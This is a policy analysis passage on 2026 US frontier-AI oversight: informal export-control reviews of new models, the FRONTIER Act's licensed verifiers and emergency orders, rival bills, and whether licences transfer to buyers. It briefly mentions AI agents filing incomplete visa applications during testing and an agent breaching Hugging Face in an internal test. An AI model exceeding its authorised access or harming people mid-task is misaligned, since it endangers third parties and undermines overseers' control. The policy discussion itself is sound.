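OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. But the company considered a temporary preview the best route to a wider release within weeks. Its own tests had found that Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, could identify flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. Axios' source justified the government's intervention by saying the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

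Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would launch GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given a "green light" after CAISI ran additional tests and officials met the company. Reuters could not initially verify this (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026), but OpenAI later confirmed the green light, according to Fortune (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, during which OpenAI made many changes.

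The limited preview lasted 13 days. It took place at the trusted-partner stage, for which the executive order sets no time limit.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to complete the voluntary framework. The administration reportedly finished it early that month but declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Adam Conner, the think tank's vice president for technology policy, wrote the article.

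The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could stop Britain's AI Security Institute from testing an American model before release, as the institute did with Fable.

There is a good reason to keep part of such a framework secret. If the government published its cyber tests, a developer could train a model to pass them without making it safer, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses most concerned officials. That reason does not extend to deadlines or appeals, which a government can publish without revealing any test. The public record leaves the following points open:

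| Matter | What is public | What is unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | The NSA's director sets a threshold based on cyber capabilities | The threshold, and whether other dangers count |
| Tests | The cyber benchmark is classified, and CAISI tested GPT-5.6 | What result a model needs, and which agency has the final word |
| Time limits | The government may have access for up to 30 days before trusted partners do | How long the trusted-partner stage may last, and what happens if officials do not answer |
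| Early access | Developers and officials choose trusted partners together | How they choose, and whether officials can veto a customer |
| Reasons | Lutnick's first letter cited a general risk of military intelligence use | Whether officials must give a developer written reasons and evidence |
| Review by a court | The executive order creates no enforceable rights | Whether a developer can appeal against a delay |

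In their letter, the House members asked several of the same questions. They wanted to know what criteria Lutnick would use to restore access to Anthropic's models, how long the decision would take and who would make it. They also asked whether the department had evaluated competing models against the same standard.

A court could more easily review an export order than a request. If officials asked Tarn to wait and the company agreed, there might be no formal decision to challenge. Companies still waiting for an answer under China's filing system face a similar problem.

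Even an export order is difficult to challenge. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the main statute that lets people sue federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, brought such a challenge in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which allowed the government to argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

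### Could the companies have refused?

Conner criticizes the reviews as de facto licensing because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. It makes these decisions without a statute and largely in secret.

Conner worries mainly about favouritism. Officials could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a company's release while clearing a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but he also points to an existing conflict. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, which led some observers to suspect that the export controls were aimed at the company. He acknowledges that restricting the models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

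The administration can point out that the text of its order requires nothing of developers. It has also tied its interventions to unusual cyber capabilities. If officials believed that a model could help a hostile intelligence service break into American networks, they had reason to act under existing laws rather than wait for Congress. The interventions were short, and both companies eventually released their models.

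Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning. In its statement of 12 June, it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if the process is transparent, fair and set out in statute.

Review was voluntary under the executive order alone, so Tarn could decline to show its model to anyone and still release it on schedule. But Anthropic could not lawfully ignore the letter of 12 June. It could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue, but it had to cut off every foreign user in the meantime.

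OpenAI's position was less clear. No report describes a legal order against it, so it could apparently have launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. But Lutnick might then have sent it the same kind of letter he had sent Anthropic two weeks earlier.

Kessler made this threat fairly explicit in July. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. His reply is the best evidence for Conner's view, because he runs the export control system and directly linked the voluntary scheme to a mandatory power.

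Export control is still a weaker power than licensing the development or deployment of models. It does not stop Tarn from training a model, using it internally with American staff or selling it to American customers. If Tarn could verify every user's nationality, it could obey a letter like Anthropic's and keep its domestic service running. A full licensing law would close these gaps. But few developers could give up their foreign customers and employees for long, so the threat of losing them gives officials considerable influence over a launch.

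By July, a developer could legally decline a review but had to consider the risk of a worldwide shutdown with 90 minutes' notice. For a model as capable as Mythos or GPT-5.6, the arrangement worked much like a licence for release. The evidence comes from only two companies in one summer, and the unpublished framework may have changed the process since.

### The task force and the new Congress

The administration turned to voluntary promises on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page accord, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment and to accept audits and outside evaluations. Trump called this "self-policing".

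On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and examine existing laws that apply, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) adds that it will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

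Clayton argued in September that consumer-protection and product-liability law, along with agencies such as the Department of Justice, could deal with harms from AI. These laws mostly apply after a product has injured or misled someone. They might encourage Tarn to test its model more carefully, but would not ordinarily require it to wait for approval before releasing it.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the task force asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton also said the group was considering mandatory incident reporting. He cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents had submitted incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on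 the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as telling developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

On 16 November the Commerce Department addressed a related problem with a public interim rule, meant to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Unlike a private letter, a public rule informs every company of its obligations. However, this rule concerns access to chips and does not settle whether using a model is an export.

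*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month and promised more oversight of AI companies. They take control in January, shortly before the task force's report is due. Bills already before Congress would replace the informal reviews with statutory powers.

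## Bills in Congress to license auditors and block unsafe models

The leading frontier AI bill in the House of Representatives would license the private organisations that check developers, but not the developers themselves. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In the Senate, negotiators were drafting a different bill that would let the government block a model's release.

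The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing it in that form and asked for a narrower ban on state laws and stronger federal powers. The July bill narrowed the ban and strengthened federal powers.

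### Which developers the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as New York's RAISE Act, 10^26 operations. It sorts developers into three classes by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. Each class also has the duties of the classes below it.

| Class | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
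|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Register every year; publish and follow a risk framework; hire an auditor annually; report every three months on risks from internal use |
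| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation |

A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher class. Suppose Tarn, the developer in the earlier examples, had spent $12 billion on AI but sold almost nothing. It would stay in the lowest class, with no duty to register or hire an auditor, even if its model were the most capable in the world. The Commerce Department could not correct this by regulation, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them.

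The register closely resembles New York's and requires the same information about owners and contacts, but the fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day instead of $1,000. Unlike New York's Act, the bill also counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody has been hurt.

### The verifier's licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will prescribe fixes and check that developers make them, how it will keep its methods up to date, and who will do the work. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

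The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. This standard would be hard to apply because a verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent verifiers could disagree about the same test results. A very useful model could also pass while remaining quite dangerous.

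The bill leaves most of the independence rules for licensed verifiers to regulations, which are due 180 days after enactment. The regulations must require verifiers to report their funding sources and to examine their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The bill is stricter about the auditors that large developers hire for annual audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result. The bill does not apply these two rules to licensed verifiers, although the Under Secretary could add them.

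The regulations must require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on finding that:

- the verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the verifier has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change has compromised its independence;
- models it verified do not reach the acceptable level;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to meet its obligations under the bill.

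On the fourth ground, a verifier can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to document problems in writing. The last ground is so broad that, read literally, a verifier could lose its licence over one late report.

The bill sets no term for the licence. Unless the regulations add one, a verifier would keep its licence until the Under Secretary revoked it, with no fixed date for re-examination. The bill also does not limit transfer. If an AI company bought a verifier, the Under Secretary could revoke the licence for loss of independence, but the bill does not require approval before the sale.

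### What a verifier can make a developer do

If Tarn were in the top class, it would have to give its verifier access to the staff, systems and unredacted records that the assessment reasonably requires. The verifier would report at least every six months to Tarn and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Tarn could not withhold a bad report from the Under Secretary. Tarn would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether that response was adequate. Tarn would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

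A bad report would not stop Tarn from releasing the model. Tarn could owe up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but the penalty clause does not list failure to make the recommended fixes. The regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap. Tarn would still not need government approval for the model, whereas the 2025 model law would have required a federal permit after the audit. The strongest step the verifier can take is to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, which it must do within 72 hours of finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

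### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Licensing verifiers lets the government use private expertise instead of hiring enough specialists to examine every frontier model itself. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that Congress would fail if it tried to write perfect, permanent rules. Fathom prefers a market in which verifiers compete to improve their methods and can lose their licences if their work proves unreliable.

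The government would still need experts to judge whether each applicant's methods were adequate. A critical post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, focuses on this weakness. The bill introduces the Under Secretary in a definition, has no section establishing an office, and provides fees only for the register. The deadline for retaining a verifier runs from the first licence granted to one with capacity for a client, so the duty would never begin if no verifier won a licence.

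A more serious problem is that the developer hires the verifier under the bill and would presumably pay it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal legislation, counts roughly five frontier developers, so a verifier might have only one or two clients in the top class. If Tarn dropped its verifier after a harsh report, the verifier could lose most of its business, and competing verifiers would notice.

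The threat of revocation gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but probably a weaker one than their reasons to be lenient. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could work for years before anyone discovered its mistakes. Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity might persuade firms to enter a risky business, but it removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

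The bill has some protection against captured verifiers. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and Congress's audit agency would report each year on how independent the market was. Congress could go further by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. Tarn would still bear the cost but couldn't choose a lenient verifier.

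Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. In the FRONTIER Act, a "compliance audit" is an annual check on whether a large developer has followed its own framework. Tarn could pass by faithfully following a weak framework, whereas a licensed verifier would have to judge whether the framework was good enough. Checking only for compliance gives an auditor less room to favour its client, but it also misses more. Illinois will have no evidence about how auditors behave until the audits begin.

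California's AB 1405 was introduced in 2025. That year's version would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain AI audits, and would have let the public report misconduct. This is registration, since the agency would list auditors without first approving their methods. A public list is cheap to run and would make complaints easier to trace, but it would do little to stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor on it.

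Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors, state representative Doug Fiefia said at a December event (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the same event, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The FRONTIER Act is fairly open to this objection because it does not specify how verifiers should weigh benefits against catastrophes.

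Some supporters of stronger rules would have the government do the checking. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let approved private firms take over the work only if a healthy market developed. Government assessment would avoid relying on a profession that barely exists, but the government would have to recruit specialists itself, which licensing private verifiers was meant to avoid.

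### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Against Tarn, the procedure would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. Tarn first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate.
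2. Tarn has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only after making a new finding on the current facts.

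Tarn could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Until the order was final, a court could hear only constitutional claims, so Tarn might have to keep its model offline for more than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. The order would bind Tarn's successors, so it would still apply if Tarn sold the model to Orrin.

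These rules would supply much of what the government's informal reviews lacked in the summer of 2026, including written reasons, deadlines and a route to court. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June controls on Anthropic, because Lutnick's letter cited use by foreign military intelligence, which a future secretary could argue is a separate ground.

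The word "imminent" also limits the power. If a model would gradually make biological weapons easier to develop over several years, officials might struggle to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Tarn could also release its model's weights on the day it published its risk report, before officials had time to issue an order.

### The Senate draft and the November proposals

The Senate bill could give the government a broader power to block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft, discussed in talks between Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design the most advanced models with the aim of preventing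 catastrophic risks.

By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. The bill would create approval regulation if developers had to submit models and wait for an answer. If developers could release models unless officials intervened, the bill would be closer to the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, perhaps with a lower bar for using it.

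On 19 November, Representative Trahan released a summary of changes to the FRONTIER Act. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs's office presented as a bipartisan proposal in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

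Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was trying to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ended. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, so it apparently would not cover that breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use.

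Anthropic circulated a draft of its own that would make it harder to stop a model. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review developers regularly, but the department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A judge would check the evidence before Tarn lost access to its model, which would cause some delay in an emergency. In an outline published on 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who thinks slowing down is not enough and who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

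*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners working inside the companies would then apply this common standard, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets each verifier propose its own methods.

### Prospects after the midterm elections

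None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda, so their draft will depend more on Klobuchar and her party.

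A majority is not enough to overcome Trump's opposition to binding rules. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an ordinary bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, while overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Obernolte's position therefore matters. He had not accepted Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she might proceed without him.

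The bills differ partly on state laws. The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Trahan's November version would instead set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

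Schruers wants one national standard because complying with different state rules is costly, especially for small companies. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The argument about small companies is weaker for frontier laws, because the heaviest duties in those laws fall on companies that spend billions.

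Supporters of stronger rules want to keep the state laws. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. If Illinois required a tougher audit than Congress did, Tarn would have to pass it under Trahan's new version, but probably not under the bill she and Obernolte introduced in July.

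## Whether a licence can pass to a new owner

AI companies and their models sometimes change owners, so a licensing law has to specify whether the licence passes to the new owner. Under a flat ban, only the original holder can use the licence, and a buyer must apply for its own. A consent rule allows a transfer once the authority has approved the new holder. A notice rule lets the holder transfer the licence by notifying the authority, without needing its approval. Section 514 of New York's licensing bill is a flat ban, apparently copied from the state's Banking Law, so any reasons for applying such a ban to AI have to come from elsewhere.

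### Reasons for a non-transferable licence

The most common reason for banning transfers is that the authority judged one particular holder. Its findings about Tarn, the developer in the earlier examples, don't apply to Orrin, the company that wants to buy Tarn's model. This is a good reason to examine Orrin, but the authority can also do that under a rule that allows transfers with its consent. *Transfer of licenses*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), sets out such a rule for nuclear reactors. A buyer must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the same information about its identity, technical ability and finances as a first-time applicant. The NRC approves the transfer if the buyer is qualified and the transfer is otherwise lawful.

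This review can be narrower than the original one. According to NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers*, transfers generally don't change how a plant operates, so staff mainly check that the new licensee can pay to run the plant and eventually decommission it. A new owner could change how an AI model is run much more, and much faster. Orrin could dismiss Tarn's safety team or lift its limits on customers within days of the sale, so an AI authority would have to examine Orrin's plans as well as its finances.

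Another reason is that responsibility should stay traceable. If somebody found a stolen copy of Tarn's model a year after the sale, investigators would need to know which company had lost it. The Drug Enforcement Administration deals with a similar problem when a company that handles controlled drugs, such as opioids, sells its business. FindLaw explains that a complete inventory is required on the day of the transfer, and that it serves as the seller's last and the buyer's first. The seller remains responsible for the accuracy of earlier records, and the buyer must keep them. Tarn and Orrin could likewise list every copy of the weights and everyone with access to them. Their list would be less reliable than a drug inventory, because an inspector can count pills but may never find a copy of the weights that Tarn left off.

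Legislators may also want to stop companies from hoarding licences or trading them for profit. This is a serious problem when the government limits the number of licences. New York City limits taxi medallions, and in 2014 one could sell for more than $1 million. The main AI proposals set no such limit, but if approval took a year, a company with a licence and no model might still be worth buying. A flat ban on transfers would not prevent this if the buyer acquired the company's shares.

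The Environmental Protection Agency has a more precise rule for pesticides. One company may transfer a product's registration to another, but the transfer document must contain certain conditions, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations. The registration cannot serve as security for a loan, and it cannot return to the seller without a new agreement that the agency approves. These conditions restrict the use of registrations as financial assets but still allow genuine sales.

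Foreign or hidden control is probably the strongest reason to worry about a change of owner, but a flat ban on transferring licences does little to prevent it. A hostile government could buy Tarn's shares through another company and leave the licence in Tarn's name. The federal rules on dangerous pathogens cover the people who control a company. eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* requires anyone who owns at least 50% of a private laboratory company, or manages its work with the pathogens, to pass a security assessment by the Attorney General. The company must also get approval before any change in its ownership or control. The rules call this permission a registration, but it works as a licence because officials can refuse it. The 50% threshold can miss an investor who controls the company with a 40% stake, as can the 50% threshold for listed companies in New York's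 RAISE Act.

The four reasons support reviewing new owners and keeping good records of each sale, and a consent rule can provide both. The best remaining argument for a flat ban on transfers is that a new application holds the buyer to current standards. If Tarn obtained its licence in 2027 and sold it to Orrin in 2030, a quick review of Orrin might leave the 2027 security conditions in place. A consent rule could prevent this by requiring the authority to update the conditions at each transfer.

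### What aviation and medicine allow

American aviation law has a different transfer rule for each of three permissions connected with the same aircraft. The holder of a type certificate, which approves a design, may sell it or license another company to use it. eCFR's *Transferability* requires the holder to notify the FAA in writing beforehand, while the older wording in RisingUp's *Transferability* allowed notice up to 30 days after the transfer. The holder may transfer the certificate to a company under another country's aviation authority only if the United States has an agreement with that country to accept the product.

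A production certificate lets a company manufacture aircraft to an approved design. The FAA may inspect the holder's quality system and factories and watch its tests, according to GPO's *Issuance* (2014). The holder may not transfer the certificate, according to CustomsMobile's *Transferability*. A company that buys a design must therefore meet the production rules itself to build it, with a narrow exception for a single aircraft, under CustomsMobile's *Manufacture of new aircraft, aircraft engines, and propellers*.

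An airworthiness certificate covers one particular aircraft and passes to the buyer when the aircraft is sold, according to the eCFR. The buyer must register the aircraft, and it must still match its approved design, according to the FAA's *Standard Airworthiness Certificates*.

These rules suggest that a permission based on the holder's abilities should stay with the holder, while one based on a design can pass to a new owner. Drug approvals fit this pattern. FindLaw's *Change in ownership of an application* says a company can transfer its approved application by notifying the FDA. The new owner must accept the agreements, promises and conditions in the former owner's application, and must tell the FDA if it changes how it makes or labels the drug. FDA staff check that both companies have submitted the required documents, according to the agency's guidance, but they don't assess the new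 owner's character.

| Permission | What it mainly depends on | What happens when the owner changes |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate (14 CFR 21.47) | An aircraft design | The holder may transfer it after written notice |
| Production certificate (14 CFR 21.144) | A manufacturer's quality system | The holder may not transfer it |
| Airworthiness certificate (14 CFR 21.179) | One aircraft | It passes with the aircraft |
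| Drug approval (21 CFR 314.72) | Evidence about a drug | The holder may transfer it by notice, and the buyer takes on its commitments |
| Reactor licence (10 CFR 50.80) | A plant and its owner | The NRC must consent, even to an indirect change of control |
| Pathogen registration (42 CFR 73.7) | People, a site and its security | Officials must approve the change first |
| Controlled-drug registration (21 CFR 1301.52) | The registered person or company | Transfer needs written consent, and the registration ends if the holder ceases to exist |
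| Explosives licence (27 CFR 555.53 and 555.57) | The licensed person or company | The holder may not transfer it, but new shareholders may take control and give notice afterwards |

Radio equipment authorisation is one exception to this pattern. The Federal Communications Commission authorises the equipment by examining the product, but it generally forbids the holder to transfer the authorisation. According to CustomsMobile's *Changes in name, address, ownership or control of grantee*, the holder may instead license another company to make the equipment under the same identifying code. The commission can then trace every device to one responsible company, even if a different company built it.

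Another exception is the provisional airworthiness certificate, which an aircraft can receive before it completes the full approval process. According to CustomsMobile's *Transferability*, a Class I certificate cannot be transferred, and a Class II certificate can be transferred only to an airline eligible to apply for one. The authority may have to rely more on the operator when it is less certain about the product.

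Provisional certificates may suit AI better than drug approvals do. Tests of frontier models are incomplete, so developers rely heavily on monitoring after release, and Orrin might be much worse at monitoring than Tarn. The approval could therefore pass to Orrin, provided Orrin already held a company licence.

### A sale under three rules

Suppose a company called Tarn holds a licence to develop and run a frontier model, and nobody may do either without one. The effect of each transfer rule depends on what happens to the company or its model.

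| Event | Flat ban | Consent rule | Notice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin buys Tarn's shares | Tarn keeps its licence, with no review | The purchase waits for approval if the rule covers indirect control | If the rule covers share sales, the authority learns of the purchase but cannot stop it |
| Tarn sells its only copy of the weights to Orrin | Orrin needs its own licence to run the model | Orrin may take over Tarn's licence if the authority agrees | Orrin may take over the licence after notice |
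| Tarn goes bankrupt | Creditors cannot sell the licence with the model | An approved buyer can take over both | Any buyer can take over both after notice |
| Tarn publishes the weights | The rule does not apply | The rule does not apply | The rule does not apply |
| A customer fine-tunes the model | The rule does not apply | The rule does not apply | The rule does not apply |

#### Buying the shares

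A flat ban on transfers may not cover the share purchase, because a company is legally separate from its shareholders. Orrin buys the shares from Tarn's investors, and Tarn itself transfers nothing. Under the federal explosives rules, eCFR's *License and permit not transferable* requires anyone who buys a licensed explosives business to obtain a licence before starting work. But if the buyer takes control through the company's stock, ATF's *Change of control, change in responsible persons, and change of employees* requires only that the company give notice within 30 days of the change. The buyer can run the business under the old licence until it expires, when the company must file a new application.

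Lawyers can also arrange a merger so that the licensed company survives. Orrin would set up a subsidiary and merge it into Tarn, leaving Tarn as the licence holder with Orrin as its new parent. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that this kind of merger generally did not assign the surviving company's contracts. A ban on assigning licences might not cover such a merger, for the same reason.

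A rule based only on who legally holds the licence can also lead to unnecessary reviews. Companies that ship certain hazardous materials must register with the Department of Transportation, and an existing company cannot transfer its registration to a new one. PHMSA (2016), the agency responsible, warns that a change from "Company X" to "Company X, Inc." may indicate a new legal structure, which could require a new registration. Such a change could trigger a review of a company whose managers and owners had stayed the same, while a takeover of a company that kept its name triggered none.

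Nuclear law covers share purchases much better. Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act, quoted in a government notice on vLex, forbids anyone to transfer a licence "directly or indirectly, through transfer of control" without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent. Even placing a new holding company above the licensee counts as an indirect transfer. The rule for uranium and thorium also allows transfers with consent, although its title on FindLaw, *Inalienability of licenses*, suggests a flat ban.

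How officials interpret such a rule may matter more than its wording. In one piece of guidance, the NRC considered the sale of a parent company whose two subsidiaries held licences for nuclear materials. It concluded that the sale needed no approval if the licensees kept their names and the people running daily operations stayed largely the same. The guidance may no longer apply, but it shows how an agency could narrow a consent rule that covers "indirect" transfers. An AI law could prevent this by defining control, for example as the power to appoint directors or to decide when a model is released.

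#### Selling the weights

A sale of the weights is simpler if Tarn deletes its own copies, because only Orrin then needs a licence. Under a flat ban on transfers, Orrin has to apply for a new licence and wait. Under a consent or notice rule, Orrin can take over Tarn's licence. If Tarn keeps a copy, both companies need a licence, and transferring Tarn's to Orrin would leave Tarn without one.

The split between type and production certificates offers a way to handle this. Tarn could license Orrin to use the approved model, and Orrin would separately have to show that it could run the model safely. In aviation, CustomsMobile's *Responsibilities of type certificate holders who license the type certificate* requires the holder to give the manufacturer a written agreement acceptable to the FAA. The comparison is imperfect because an aircraft manufacturer needs a factory, whereas Orrin could copy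 Tarn's model in minutes. The authority would therefore need to examine Orrin's security before Tarn sent the file. If Orrin needed a licence only to run the model, the weights would be unprotected until it applied for one.

#### Bankruptcy

If Tarn goes bankrupt, its weights may be its most valuable asset, and a court may order their sale. The authority would then need to know who could lawfully guard the weights and keep the service running until a buyer appeared. A flat ban on transfers can leave nobody with a valid licence to do either. The explosives rules avoid this problem by letting a bankruptcy trustee carry on the business for the rest of the licence's term, provided the trustee notifies the agency within 30 days.

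Nuclear law separates ownership from permission to operate. The consent rule covers involuntary transfers. The NRC may ask an applicant for a court order confirming its right to possess the plant, but the order does not replace the licence. Similarly, a court could decide that Orrin had bought Tarn's weights, but the licensing authority would still decide whether Orrin could use them.

#### Publishing and fine-tuning

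If Tarn publishes its model weights, it still holds its licence and there is no buyer to examine. To allow or forbid publication, a licensing law would have to address it directly, as section 518 of New York's bill does for source code.

Fine-tuning also changes the model without changing its owner. If a customer fine-tunes it on Tarn's servers, Tarn keeps the weights and can refuse a dangerous request, but if the customer has its own copy, Tarn may never know what changed. Under aviation law, an airworthiness certificate stays valid only while the aircraft meets its approved design. An approval for an AI model could similarly cover only the version the authority examined, plus specified kinds of change. The law would then have to determine who was responsible for the altered version.

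### How the European AI Act reassigns responsibility

The EU's AI Act deals with this question in Article 25. It does not license developers, so there is no licence to transfer. Instead, it moves the provider's duties for a high-risk system to whoever takes one of three steps:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifying such a system so that it remains high-risk;
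- changing the purpose of another AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

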